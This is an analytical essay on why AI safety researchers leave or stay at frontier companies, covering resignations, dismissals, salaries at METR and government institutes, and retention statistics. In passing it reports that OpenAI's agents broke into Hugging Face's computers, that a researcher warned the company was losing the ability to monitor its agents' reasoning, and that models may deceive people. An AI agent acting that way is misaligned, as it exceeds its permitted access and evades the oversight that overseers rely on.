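Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, rather than on safety research. After doing this work at OpenAI for most of three years, he moved to Anthropic in May 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Four months later he resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

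According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Coxon took his concerns to his managers before leaving. He also considered moving to a safety role at Anthropic, but decided that even this would make him complicit in the race. He met Kokotajlo, who told him that leaving was the right decision.

Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere, and told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He objected that competition would eventually force any company to cut corners, and that nobody could build frontier AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic might therefore have kept all its promises and still lost him. Leike could solve his problem by changing employers, but Coxon had come to doubt that any frontier company could act responsibly on its own.

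He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. If he had held a $4 million grant vesting over four years, he would have received an eighth of it, or $500,000, by staying those two months. If the company had set the number of shares at the early-summer price, that eighth would have been worth about $700,000 at the November listing. Axios contrasted him with researchers who had left other companies after years of work, presumably with vested shares.

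But he kept his OpenAI shares. When a Stanford professor asked him why, he agreed that they were "blood money" and said that he liked money, as quoted in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The promise is weaker evidence than his decision to give up shares at Anthropic, because he made it under public pressure and has not yet carried it out.

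Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote in reply that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

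Hubinger and Coxon therefore agreed about the danger but disagreed about where a worried person should work. A researcher may stay at a frontier company without being satisfied with its plans. Hubinger's reply also counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, since a researcher at a company that punished criticism would have been less likely to write it.

### Robinson, October 2026

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and was in charge of its safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is too risky to release. In early October he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

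He criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that they grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* quotes his view that the company's safety approach begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

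According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The company cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, which supports this, but Robinson could answer that cancelling a model after training it is still trial and error. They disagree mainly about how large a failure a company can safely learn from.

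Robinson knew more about OpenAI's safety procedures than almost anyone who had left before him. He had also written the documents that the company used to show the public that it was careful, so criticising them was awkward for him. How much he gave up in shares is unknown.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the time Robinson left. The researchers and the company disagree about why. Because the three did not choose to leave, their departures are not evidence of what they would have given up.

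OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied that they were fired for raising safety concerns. The leaders gave no details, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

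The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when METR investigated how the company's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said a manager told him verbally that he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The article also reports that Balesni denied leaking intellectual property.

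Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. The three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He alleged that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and agreed that the industry should keep its models monitorable.

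Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs to protect trade secrets and security details, and a researcher whose job is to talk to outside evaluators can easily share more than a manager would like. Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have treated an employee who criticized it less the same way. In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired two superalignment researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said he too had removed sensitive material from a document he shared.

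Whatever the truth, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Wang warned that colleagues would conclude they could be next if they worked closely with outside safety groups. If a researcher has $20 million of unvested shares and criticising a launch raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, speaking up costs her $1 million on average. A rival willing to replace her shares would remove most of that cost, so a good outside offer protects people who criticise their employer as well as making their threats to leave more credible.

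### Letters from people who stay

In July 2026, employees and leaders of several AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that industry, governments and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees backed it.

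The signatories included Amodei, his fellow Anthropic founder Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. An employee takes little risk by signing something her own bosses have signed, so a signature is weak evidence of her commitment. But the letter was still useful because each company's staff learned from it that many people at rival companies also wanted the option of a slowdown. Nobody will propose a slowdown if each company's staff think that only they would accept it.

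Staff have also influenced their employers directly. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers said they had helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers it had previously resisted. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers at Anthropic complicated that company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

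The researchers have influence partly because they are hard to replace. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company's policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. Public opinion was also turning against AI, and executives expected some regulation whatever their staff thought. It is therefore hard to say how much difference the researchers made, though Brockman's decision is difficult to explain without their influence.

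### What a resignation shows

A researcher who gives up a great deal of money by resigning has shown that she believes what she says, but she may still be wrong. We learn more about the company if she describes something specific that others can check. Leike said his team lacked computing power, and Fortune's reporting supported him. Coxon's main claim was a prediction about where competition would lead, so his four months at Anthropic gave him less of an advantage over outsiders in judging it.

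One public resignation is also weak evidence. Suppose that each year 1% of safety researchers at a well-run company resign in protest, compared with 4% at a badly run one. If each company employs 100 of them, the chance of at least one such resignation in a year is 63% at the well-run company and 98% at the badly run one. Four in a year would be much stronger evidence, since exactly four are about 13 times as likely at the badly run company. These figures assume that people decide independently, but one departure can encourage the next, and Robinson described himself as joining "a parade of former colleagues".

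Quitting in public can bring rewards that partly make up for the lost pay. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within two days, and he later testified at a New York City Council hearing and spoke at Stanford. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone. A well-known critic may get book contracts, speaking fees or a job at an organisation that shares her views. These rewards, and the admiration that comes with them, make it harder to tell who would have resigned without public attention.

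Hiring a publicist doesn't show that a researcher resigned insincerely, because someone who sincerely thought the public was in danger would also hire one to get people to listen. Attention can be unpleasant, too, and some employers will avoid anyone who has denounced a previous one. The rewards of resigning publicly give more reason to doubt a researcher's sincerity when she leaves with vested shares and a new job arranged than when she gives up most of her wealth, as Kokotajlo expected to.

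Researchers who resign may be unsure what they achieved by leaving. Two months after resigning, Coxon told an audience at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying at Anthropic to do safety research, and that he might go back to an AI company one day.

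## How nonprofits and government institutes recruit without matching company pay

A researcher who no longer wants to work for a frontier company can still do safety research at a nonprofit, a government institute or a university. These employers can't offer shares, and most also pay lower salaries. To compete, they have to stretch their budgets and offer things a company can't easily provide, such as the freedom to criticise frontier companies.

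### What they pay

METR's salaries are close to those of the companies whose models it tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) advertised base pay of $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff, and was willing to pay exceptional researchers much more. The maximum is slightly above the $500,000 that Anthropic listed for its alignment researchers in March. METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, which seems fair if company shares are excluded.

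METR's advertised pay has risen quickly. In April 2025, METR offered $158,000 to $276,000. Its March 2026 advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered $250,000 to $450,000. Both ends of the range rose by about 60%, although the advertisements were for different jobs.

Governments pay much less than companies. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute advertised salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for its Misuse Red Team, which attacks AI models' safeguards to find their weaknesses. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of a federal agency, and the law limited most federal salaries to $195,200 in 2025. The European AI Office hires many specialists as contract staff on EU pay scales, where most earn less than €100,000 a year before allowances.

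University researchers usually earn even less. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, pays roughly what a London university would. In June 2026 it offered a researcher £45,505 to £51,465 on a two-year contract, and in July it advertised a more senior post paying up to £58,482.

The table compares these salaries with the midpoints of Anthropic's base pay ranges for researchers, which are $425,000 in San Francisco and £260,000 in London. The last column adds shares worth $200,000 a year, or about £150,000 at $1.33 to the pound.

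| Job | Yearly pay | Labour donation, salary only | Labour donation, with shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR technical staff | $394,000 | $31,000 | $231,000 |
| US federal maximum (2025) | $195,200 | $230,000 | $430,000 |
| AI Security Institute, top level | £145,000 | £115,000 | £265,000 |
| AI Security Institute, middle level | £110,000 | £150,000 | £300,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute researcher | £48,000 | £212,000 | £362,000 |

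These labour donations are for someone who could get the Anthropic job. Many junior researchers at the Turing could not, so their donations are smaller, and some senior people at METR could get far more than the midpoint. Almost all of what the METR researcher gives up is shares. If Anthropic offered her $4 million in shares over four years, she would give up more than $1 million a year to work at METR, even though her salary would hardly change.

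### Getting round the limits on pay

Donations let nonprofits pay more than a government or university could, but the money can run out quickly. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, had more than 40 staff and over $40 million in funding when it advertised for its first in-house recruiter, at $110,000 to $140,000. It planned to roughly double in size within 18 months. With 80 employees, $40 million would last two years if each cost an average of $250,000 a year, including benefits, or one year if each cost $500,000.

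The AI Security Institute gets round civil service pay scales with an allowance for technical skills. A researcher at the top level receives £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 allowance. According to the institute's *Careers* page, the allowance appears on the same payslip as salary and staff can spend it as they like. However, the institute's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary only, which comes to about £21,600 at the top level. The same rate on the full £145,000 would come to about £42,000.

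Even with the allowance, the institute's pay hasn't risen with the market. An October 2025 advertisement for a *Research Scientist* there listed total pay of £65,000 to £75,000 at the lowest level, and the range was the same 11 months later. The base salary rose by £4,130 in that time, but the allowance fell by the same amount. At the current pension rate, a researcher at that level gained about £1,200 a year in pension contributions and nothing in take-home pay.

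Governments can also take researchers on secondment, which means they work for the institute for an agreed period while remaining employed elsewhere. The AI Security Institute uses secondments and consulting contracts as well as permanent jobs. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. These researchers can stay on their employer's payroll, so the federal pay cap need not apply to them. Ordinary companies can't take part, so agencies can't borrow staff from OpenAI this way, but they also avoid having researchers test their own employer's models.

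A short commitment reduces how much pay a recruit gives up. Someone who takes a mid-level job at the AI Security Institute gives up £150,000 in salary if she stays one year and £750,000 if she stays five, and if she is on secondment she has a job to return to. But the institute may spend months teaching her how it works and lose her soon afterwards.

The European AI Office can buy research from organisations that have more freedom to set pay. FAR.AI, for example, says the EU selected it to evaluate whether AI models increase the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. FAR.AI sets its researchers' pay, but the office still needs enough experts of its own to judge the results.

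Fellowships help small nonprofits in a similar way. When MATS pays a fellow's stipend, her mentor's organisation gets several months of research without adding her to its payroll.

All these employers can also recruit people who have already become rich from company shares. A researcher who leaves with $10 million after tax could spend 3% of it a year, or $300,000, on top of her new salary. At METR's midpoint salary, she would have nearly $700,000 a year before tax on the salary, so she could easily afford to turn down a company's offer. Anthropic's listing should make many more people rich in this way. But an employer that relied on them would miss equally good researchers who had never worked for a frontier company, and some of those it hired would still own shares in companies they were meant to evaluate. An evaluator could ask them to sell the shares, or not assign them to work on those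 companies' models.

### Visas, vetting and slow decisions

American nonprofits that do research have an advantage in hiring foreigners. The United States limits how many new H-1B visas most companies can get each year and allocates them by lottery, but the nonprofit METR is exempt from the limit and can apply at any time. The exemption can also help METR keep people, since a researcher who has never been through the lottery would normally have to enter it before moving to a company on an H-1B.

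The British government's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, but it strongly prefers red-team applicants who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. An experienced researcher in San Francisco might therefore be willing to take the pay cut and still be hard to appoint to some jobs.

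Slow hiring makes low pay a bigger handicap, and deciding faster would probably help more than a modest raise. One experienced applicant to a safety organisation went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. A candidate whose company offer expires in two weeks can't wait that long. METR pays applicants for its work tests and for a trial that typically lasts about two days, which at least compensates them for their time.

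### What they offer instead of shares

Nonprofits and government institutes can offer independence that is hard for a frontier company to match. A METR researcher who finds that a model is dangerous doesn't lose unvested shares if the launch is delayed, and her manager isn't responsible for selling the model. METR has long refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. METR and the AI Security Institute also let their staff publish, but a company may require them to keep some of what they learn confidential.

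People who test several companies' models can compare them before release, which a company's own staff rarely get to do. The AI Security Institute promises recruits early access to multiple frontier models and plenty of computing power. METR writes in its August 2026 advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* that its record includes the first independent evaluations to use internal information about how a model was trained. It has also begun placing researchers inside frontier companies to investigate incidents and test how well those companies monitor their own AI agents, according to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*.

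Such access can make up for lower pay, as extra computing power could for the nonprofit evaluator in the earlier example. But a nonprofit that relies on this access to keep staff needs the companies to keep cooperating.

Anthropic has promised to make some of this access permanent by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, according to the Tribune's *DeepMind AI safety researcher Josh Engels resigns, warns of superintelligence risks*. If Anthropic keeps that promise, working there will be less of an advantage for anyone who mainly wants to study its models.

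Government institutes can also offer influence over policy. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that it has direct lines to the prime minister's office and shares its findings with companies and other governments. Geoffrey Irving, who led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute, argues in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination is important and under-resourced, and he recommends the move to other technical people. Researchers who think no company can slow down alone have a good reason to prefer an employer that talks to all the companies.

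The work can be exhausting, however. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* relays a Financial Times report from September 2026 that several AI Security Institute employees had taken sick leave because of stress. The Financial Times's sources blamed a tight schedule for testing unreleased models and worry about what those models could do. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported similar strain, so higher pay doesn't prevent it. But the institute can't easily raise pay to compensate, and each absence leaves fewer experts to test the next model.

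### Moves in both directions

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he doubted that governments would have the will to restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening. He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible, so that companies would have more reason to deal with the risks.

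Benton thought competition pushed every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and he did not accuse Anthropic of being worse than its rivals. He thought many of his former colleagues felt trapped, because less conscientious people might replace them if they stopped, but they might contribute to enormous harm if they continued. At METR he could keep working on safety without helping a company compete.

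Josh Engels made a similar move from Google DeepMind to METR at about the same time. According to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026), he wrote that he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind, and that some friends and relatives found his decision strange because he had also turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises during training and whether current safeguards are good enough.

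Engels's choice is good evidence of commitment because he had other offers. Unlike Coxon, who left a company whose work he no longer wanted to do, Engels gave up a job he liked. How much money he gave up is unknown. METR might have matched the salaries he was offered, in which case he gave up mostly shares. Benton doesn't mention his pay or whether he still owns Anthropic shares.

Both men joined METR, whose founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. METR began as a project at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Christiano later joined the American government's AI institute.

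People also leave nonprofits and government institutes for companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he went to Anthropic. Korbak, then at the AI Security Institute, and Balesni, then at Apollo Research, published a paper in July 2025 on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. Both then moved to OpenAI. Irving has also left his post as chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, which still uses his endorsement to attract recruits.

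### Whether donors should pay for higher salaries

METR's raises show that donors can bring a nonprofit's salaries close to a company's, but matching company shares would be much harder. If ten researchers each had a share grant worth $1 million a year, matching the grants would cost $10 million a year on top of salaries.

Smaller raises can be expensive too. Suppose a nonprofit employs 20 researchers at $300,000 and raises everyone to $400,000, which attracts three more people from frontier companies. Its salary bill rises by $3.2 million, from $6 million to $9.2 million, or about $1.07 million for each extra researcher. If the raise also keeps two people who would have left, the nonprofit has five more researchers than it otherwise would, at $760,000 each.

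Whether that is worth paying depends on what the new recruits would otherwise do. Suppose a donor values a researcher's work at the nonprofit at $1.5 million a year and her work on a company's safety team at $0.8 million. Hiring her away from that team gains the donor only $0.7 million, slightly less than even the lower cost. If she would otherwise have worked on a product the donor doesn't value, the gain is the full $1.5 million and the raise is well worth its cost.

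The case for higher pay is strongest when a nonprofit needs experienced people who have had no chance to get rich. Without higher salaries, it may have to choose between researchers who already made fortunes at companies and people with few other offers. Field experiments give some support to the worry that generous pay attracts less committed applicants, but anyone who could get a company's shares would still give up a lot of money to work at a nonprofit for $400,000.

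A raise at one outside organization can also draw staff from another. At $1.33 to the pound, the top salary at the AI Security Institute is about $193,000, roughly half of METR's midpoint salary. A donor who funds METR's next raise may therefore be helping it recruit from the British government, which would not increase the number of people checking the companies from outside. A researcher's move could still be worthwhile if METR gave them better access or more freedom to publish.

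Anthropic's employees have pledged billions of dollars in shares to charity, and safety nonprofits will probably receive some of that money. A nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic would be better staffed if it used the money to match company salaries, but its budget would then depend on Anthropic's share price. Selling the shares as soon as they are donated would remove most of that dependence, but the nonprofit would still have an interest in further gifts.

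### Whether companies drain outside scrutiny

When a company hires an evaluator from a nonprofit, she may no longer be able to publish what she finds, and she gains a financial interest in the company's success. This matters most for work meant to check companies' claims. Even if Anthropic's safety team is honest, outsiders have less reason to trust its evaluation of an Anthropic model than METR's.

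The argument for working inside a company is that its staff can change a model before anyone uses it. An outside evaluator may discover that a model deceives people, but only the company can retrain it. Some research also requires experiments on the training process that no outsider has the computing power or permission to run. A researcher who invents better safeguards may therefore do the most good at a company, while one who is best at testing them may do more good elsewhere.

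Researchers who move to an AI company can also help outside evaluators. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it presumably benefited from having Korbak, who understood outside evaluation, as its main technical contact at OpenAI. But such help lasts only as long as the employer allows it, and OpenAI later dismissed Korbak.

Placing METR's researchers inside companies could give them inside access while keeping them independent, but it also makes them easier for the companies to recruit. A company that watches an evaluator work for three months will know a great deal about her ability. An evaluator who hopes for an offer may also soften her criticism of the company.

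METR can't forbid its staff to join companies they have evaluated, because such a ban would be void in California. It could stop an evaluator from working on a company's evaluations as soon as she starts discussing a job there. US law already requires federal officials to step aside from matters affecting a prospective employer while they are negotiating with it. A recusal rule at METR wouldn't stop anyone from leaving, and it would depend on evaluators admitting that they are looking for another job.

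## What turnover figures show

Benton and Engels left frontier companies for METR, and Kelly and Hubinger went the other way, but these few cases don't show how common such moves are. For that we need a retention rate, the share of a group of hires still with their employer after a stated time. The most often quoted rates come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, and cover people who joined AI companies before the bidding for researchers became extreme.

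### SignalFire's 2025 figures

SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of people who had joined Anthropic at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year. The rate was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady pace, Anthropic was losing about 11% of these hires a year, DeepMind 12%, OpenAI 18% and Meta 20%.

The 80% retention rate covers employees who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic. Fortune (2025) wrongly described it as the rate for employees hired over the last two years, which would include people who had started the month before and had hardly had time to leave.

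SignalFire also found that engineers' moves from OpenAI to Anthropic were eight times as likely as moves in the opposite direction, and that the ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to one. 王's *人才反向流動8倍差距！Anthropic憑什麼讓OpenAI工程師投靠？* presents the DeepMind figure as a count, with 11 people going to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. Counts like this exaggerate the difference in people's preferences when one company is much larger. If OpenAI had 2,000 engineers and Anthropic had 500, and eight moved to Anthropic while one moved to OpenAI, an OpenAI engineer would be only twice as likely to switch (0.4% against 0.2%). Anthropic was also growing faster, so it had more vacancies.

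In August 2025 SignalFire added a third measure, the number of engineers each company hired for every one it lost. Mint reported ratios of 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. The ratio depends on growth as much as on retention. A company that loses a fifth of its engineers in a year but hires half as many as it started with has a ratio of 2.5. One that loses only a twentieth and replaces them has a ratio of 1. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) said that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was still hard to assess because both companies were so small and young.

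SignalFire invests in young AI companies and uses the database behind its report to help them recruit, so the report also advertises its services. SignalFire does not list Anthropic among its notable investments. The report also gives percentages without the number of people each is based on, which is a bigger problem for readers.

### A very small group

According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of the year, apparently 2023, so SignalFire's Anthropic group was probably not much larger than 100 people. If the group was 85 people and the 68 who stayed included the company's seven founders, then 61 of the 78 non-founders stayed. That is 78%, which would eliminate Anthropic's lead over DeepMind.

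Its lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. If OpenAI's group had 300 people and staff at both companies were equally likely to leave, a gap of 13 percentage points would arise by chance about one time in 50.

SignalFire took its dates from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and often forget to update. TechRepublic noted that the two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta had not changed their public profiles. In a group of 85, three unrecorded departures would make a true retention rate of 76% look like 80%.

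Meta's 64% measures something different from the other rates. Meta's AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page, so the figure covers the whole business, including people who sell advertising. It also counts people who lost their jobs, and Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023.

### Later figures

SignalFire (2026), a new edition published in June, gives no retention rates for individual AI companies, and the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer was still quoting the old ones in 2026. The new edition puts yearly attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9%. Anthropic's 11% no longer looks remarkable beside that, but the comparison is rough because new hires usually leave more often than long-serving staff. People also stay in their jobs when few others are available, and hiring at those 12 companies was 25% below its 2019 level.

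The 2026 edition also found that frontier companies increasingly resemble large technology firms. Recruiting and personnel staff made up 9.2% of their employees, finance 5.1% and legal 2.3%. A company-wide retention rate is therefore a weaker measure of researcher retention than it was when nearly all employees were researchers.

SignalFire measured only a small part of Anthropic's present staff. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows that headcount grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Even if all 940 had stayed, the other 4,360 (82%) had been there for less than two years. IBTimes UK reports growth of about 170% over the last 12 months of that period, which implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025. At least 63% of the staff had therefore been there for less than a year. Until 2027, nobody can calculate a two-year rate for people who joined in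 2025.

Such fast growth makes simpler measures of turnover unreliable. If 200 people had left Anthropic in the year to September 2026, turnover would be 3.8% of the final headcount, 5.5% of the average or 10% of the starting headcount. Press figures can add another error. In late August, Fore reported that Anthropic had "more than 2,500" employees, less than half the end-of-September headcount in the later filing.

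The best recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Zeki left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, so its sample is closer to AI safety researchers than SignalFire's is.

| Company | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per departure (SignalFire, 2025) | Researchers and engineers hired per departure (Zeki) |
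|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

The two ratios for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight. We can check which is more plausible, because a company's growth and its hiring ratio together determine how many people leave:

departures ÷ starting headcount = growth ÷ (ratio − 1)

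According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by an average of 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. At those growth rates, Zeki's ratios imply yearly departures of 7% of starting headcount at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. SignalFire's ratios imply 90% and 82%, which are inconsistent with SignalFire's own retention rates. SignalFire may have counted different engineers or covered a period of slower growth.

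SignalFire's retention rates imply yearly losses of 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI, which are reasonably close to Zeki's figures. This gives some support to the claim that fewer people leave Anthropic. However, Zeki and SignalFire both rely on public information, so they could miss the same departures.

Zeki also found that DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for each departure in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left over the last 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The 78% in SignalFire's report is probably a poor guide to DeepMind today.

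### Counting safety researchers

Neither SignalFire nor Zeki separates safety researchers from other staff, and the groups would be very small if they did. Anthropic had about 40 technical safety staff on the 2025 list of organisations. In a group that size, the difference between keeping 80% and 67% is about five people.

The best-known count for a safety group comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and was down to about 16. On those figures, 14 of the 30, or 47%, had left, most of them within months. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and made this estimate after leaving, but the loss was so much faster than the company-wide rate that it would still be faster if his count contained a few errors.

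An author list gives a firmer denominator. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper by OpenAI's superalignment team, had 12 authors when it appeared in December 2023. Seven had left by the end of August 2024, including Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, whom OpenAI dismissed. Researchers who wrote famous papers on AI capabilities leave too, though apparently not as fast. Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model had 14 authors, and TechRepublic reports that 11 had gone by August 2025. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, and Zeki found that 13 had left by August 2026, five years after publication. Recruiters can find authors easily, so authors probably leave more often than their colleagues do.

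At the other extreme, all seven of Anthropic's founders still appear to work there. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) lists current jobs for four of them. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that a year later all seven jointly held the share that controls most votes. If founders left at the 11% a year implied for early staff, the chance of all seven staying for almost six years would be about 1%.

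They have reasons to stay that their employees lack. Each holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and together they run the company. Zvi reads the prospectus as passing control to the Long-Term Benefit Trust once enough of them leave. The fact that they have stayed is therefore weak evidence about whether a researcher who has to accept their decisions will stay.

For people early in their careers, it is more useful to ask whether they stay in the field. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS fellowship, reported in 2025 that about 80% of the alumni who had finished before that year were still working on AI safety. He found public profiles for 242 of 292 people, so the 80% represents about 194 people. If none of the missing 50 worked on safety, the rate would be 66%. About a tenth of those he found were working on making AI more capable.

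A researcher who leaves her employer may keep working on safety elsewhere. Leike left OpenAI and did almost the same job at Anthropic, and Benton left Anthropic to test its models from outside. High turnover at one company may therefore do little harm to safety research as a whole. It can still harm safety at that company if its models keep improving after the people who understood their dangers have left.

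### Four reasons to stay

Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, the marketplace for private shares, told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic, and that this was because they knew what leaving would cost them. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* repeats the remark but gives no figure for departures. Amodei has credited the company's mission. Staff may also stay because they enjoy working for a successful company or see nowhere better to go. All four explanations predict high retention while everything is going well, so they can be told apart only when something changes.

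| Main reason for staying | After a large fall in the share price | After staff can sell their shares | After a rival's models pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Little change | Some leave, mainly for other safety work | Little change |
| Rising shares | Recent recruits leave first | Early staff leave as their grants run out | Little change unless the shares fall |
| Company success | Little change if the models are still admired | Little change | More leave for that rival |
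| Few better places to go | Little change | Some retire or start companies | More leave only if the rival has jobs they want |

If the mission explanation is right, staff should also leave after a company breaks a promise, even if its shares are rising. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause training. Counting its safety staff before and after that decision would test this much better than relying on the few resignations that newspapers reported.

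Mission and start-up shares alone cannot explain DeepMind's old retention rate. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its early hires as Anthropic did, although its staff held shares in a large public company and it was not founded in protest at another company's approach to safety. However, it had non-compete clauses and faced little competition for researchers in Europe. According to Nolan, DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26, after rivals had expanded there. This suggests that a lack of alternatives had kept some people at DeepMind.

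Over the same period, however, DeepMind also tightened its rules on publishing research and focused more on commercial products. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

The share-price explanation does not easily account for OpenAI's retention rate. By June 2025 investors valued the company at $300 billion, nearly five times as much as Anthropic, and early staff had made a lot of money, yet OpenAI kept only 67% of its hires. Zuhayeer Musa, co-founder of the pay-data company Levels.fyi, told Business Insider that people might expect shares in the smaller company to rise further. If he is right, staff respond to the gains they expect rather than those they have already made.

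SightsIn Plus reports that investors had lined up as much as $6 billion to buy shares from Anthropic employees in a spring 2026 tender offer, but that employees were unwilling to sell that much. Their reluctance shows that they expected the shares to gain value. It doesn't show that the shares gave them a reason to stay, since people who leave keep their vested shares.

Shamos, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, made the clearest prediction based on company success. In August 2025 he called researchers' preferences "cyclic" and expected OpenAI to become the favourite again once it released GPT-5. OpenAI released the model that week, but over most of the following year people leaving DeepMind still chose Anthropic over OpenAI by 25% to 14%. This counts against a simple version of the theory. However, many programmers still preferred Anthropic's models, so Shamos could reply that GPT-5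 never took the lead among the people who mattered.

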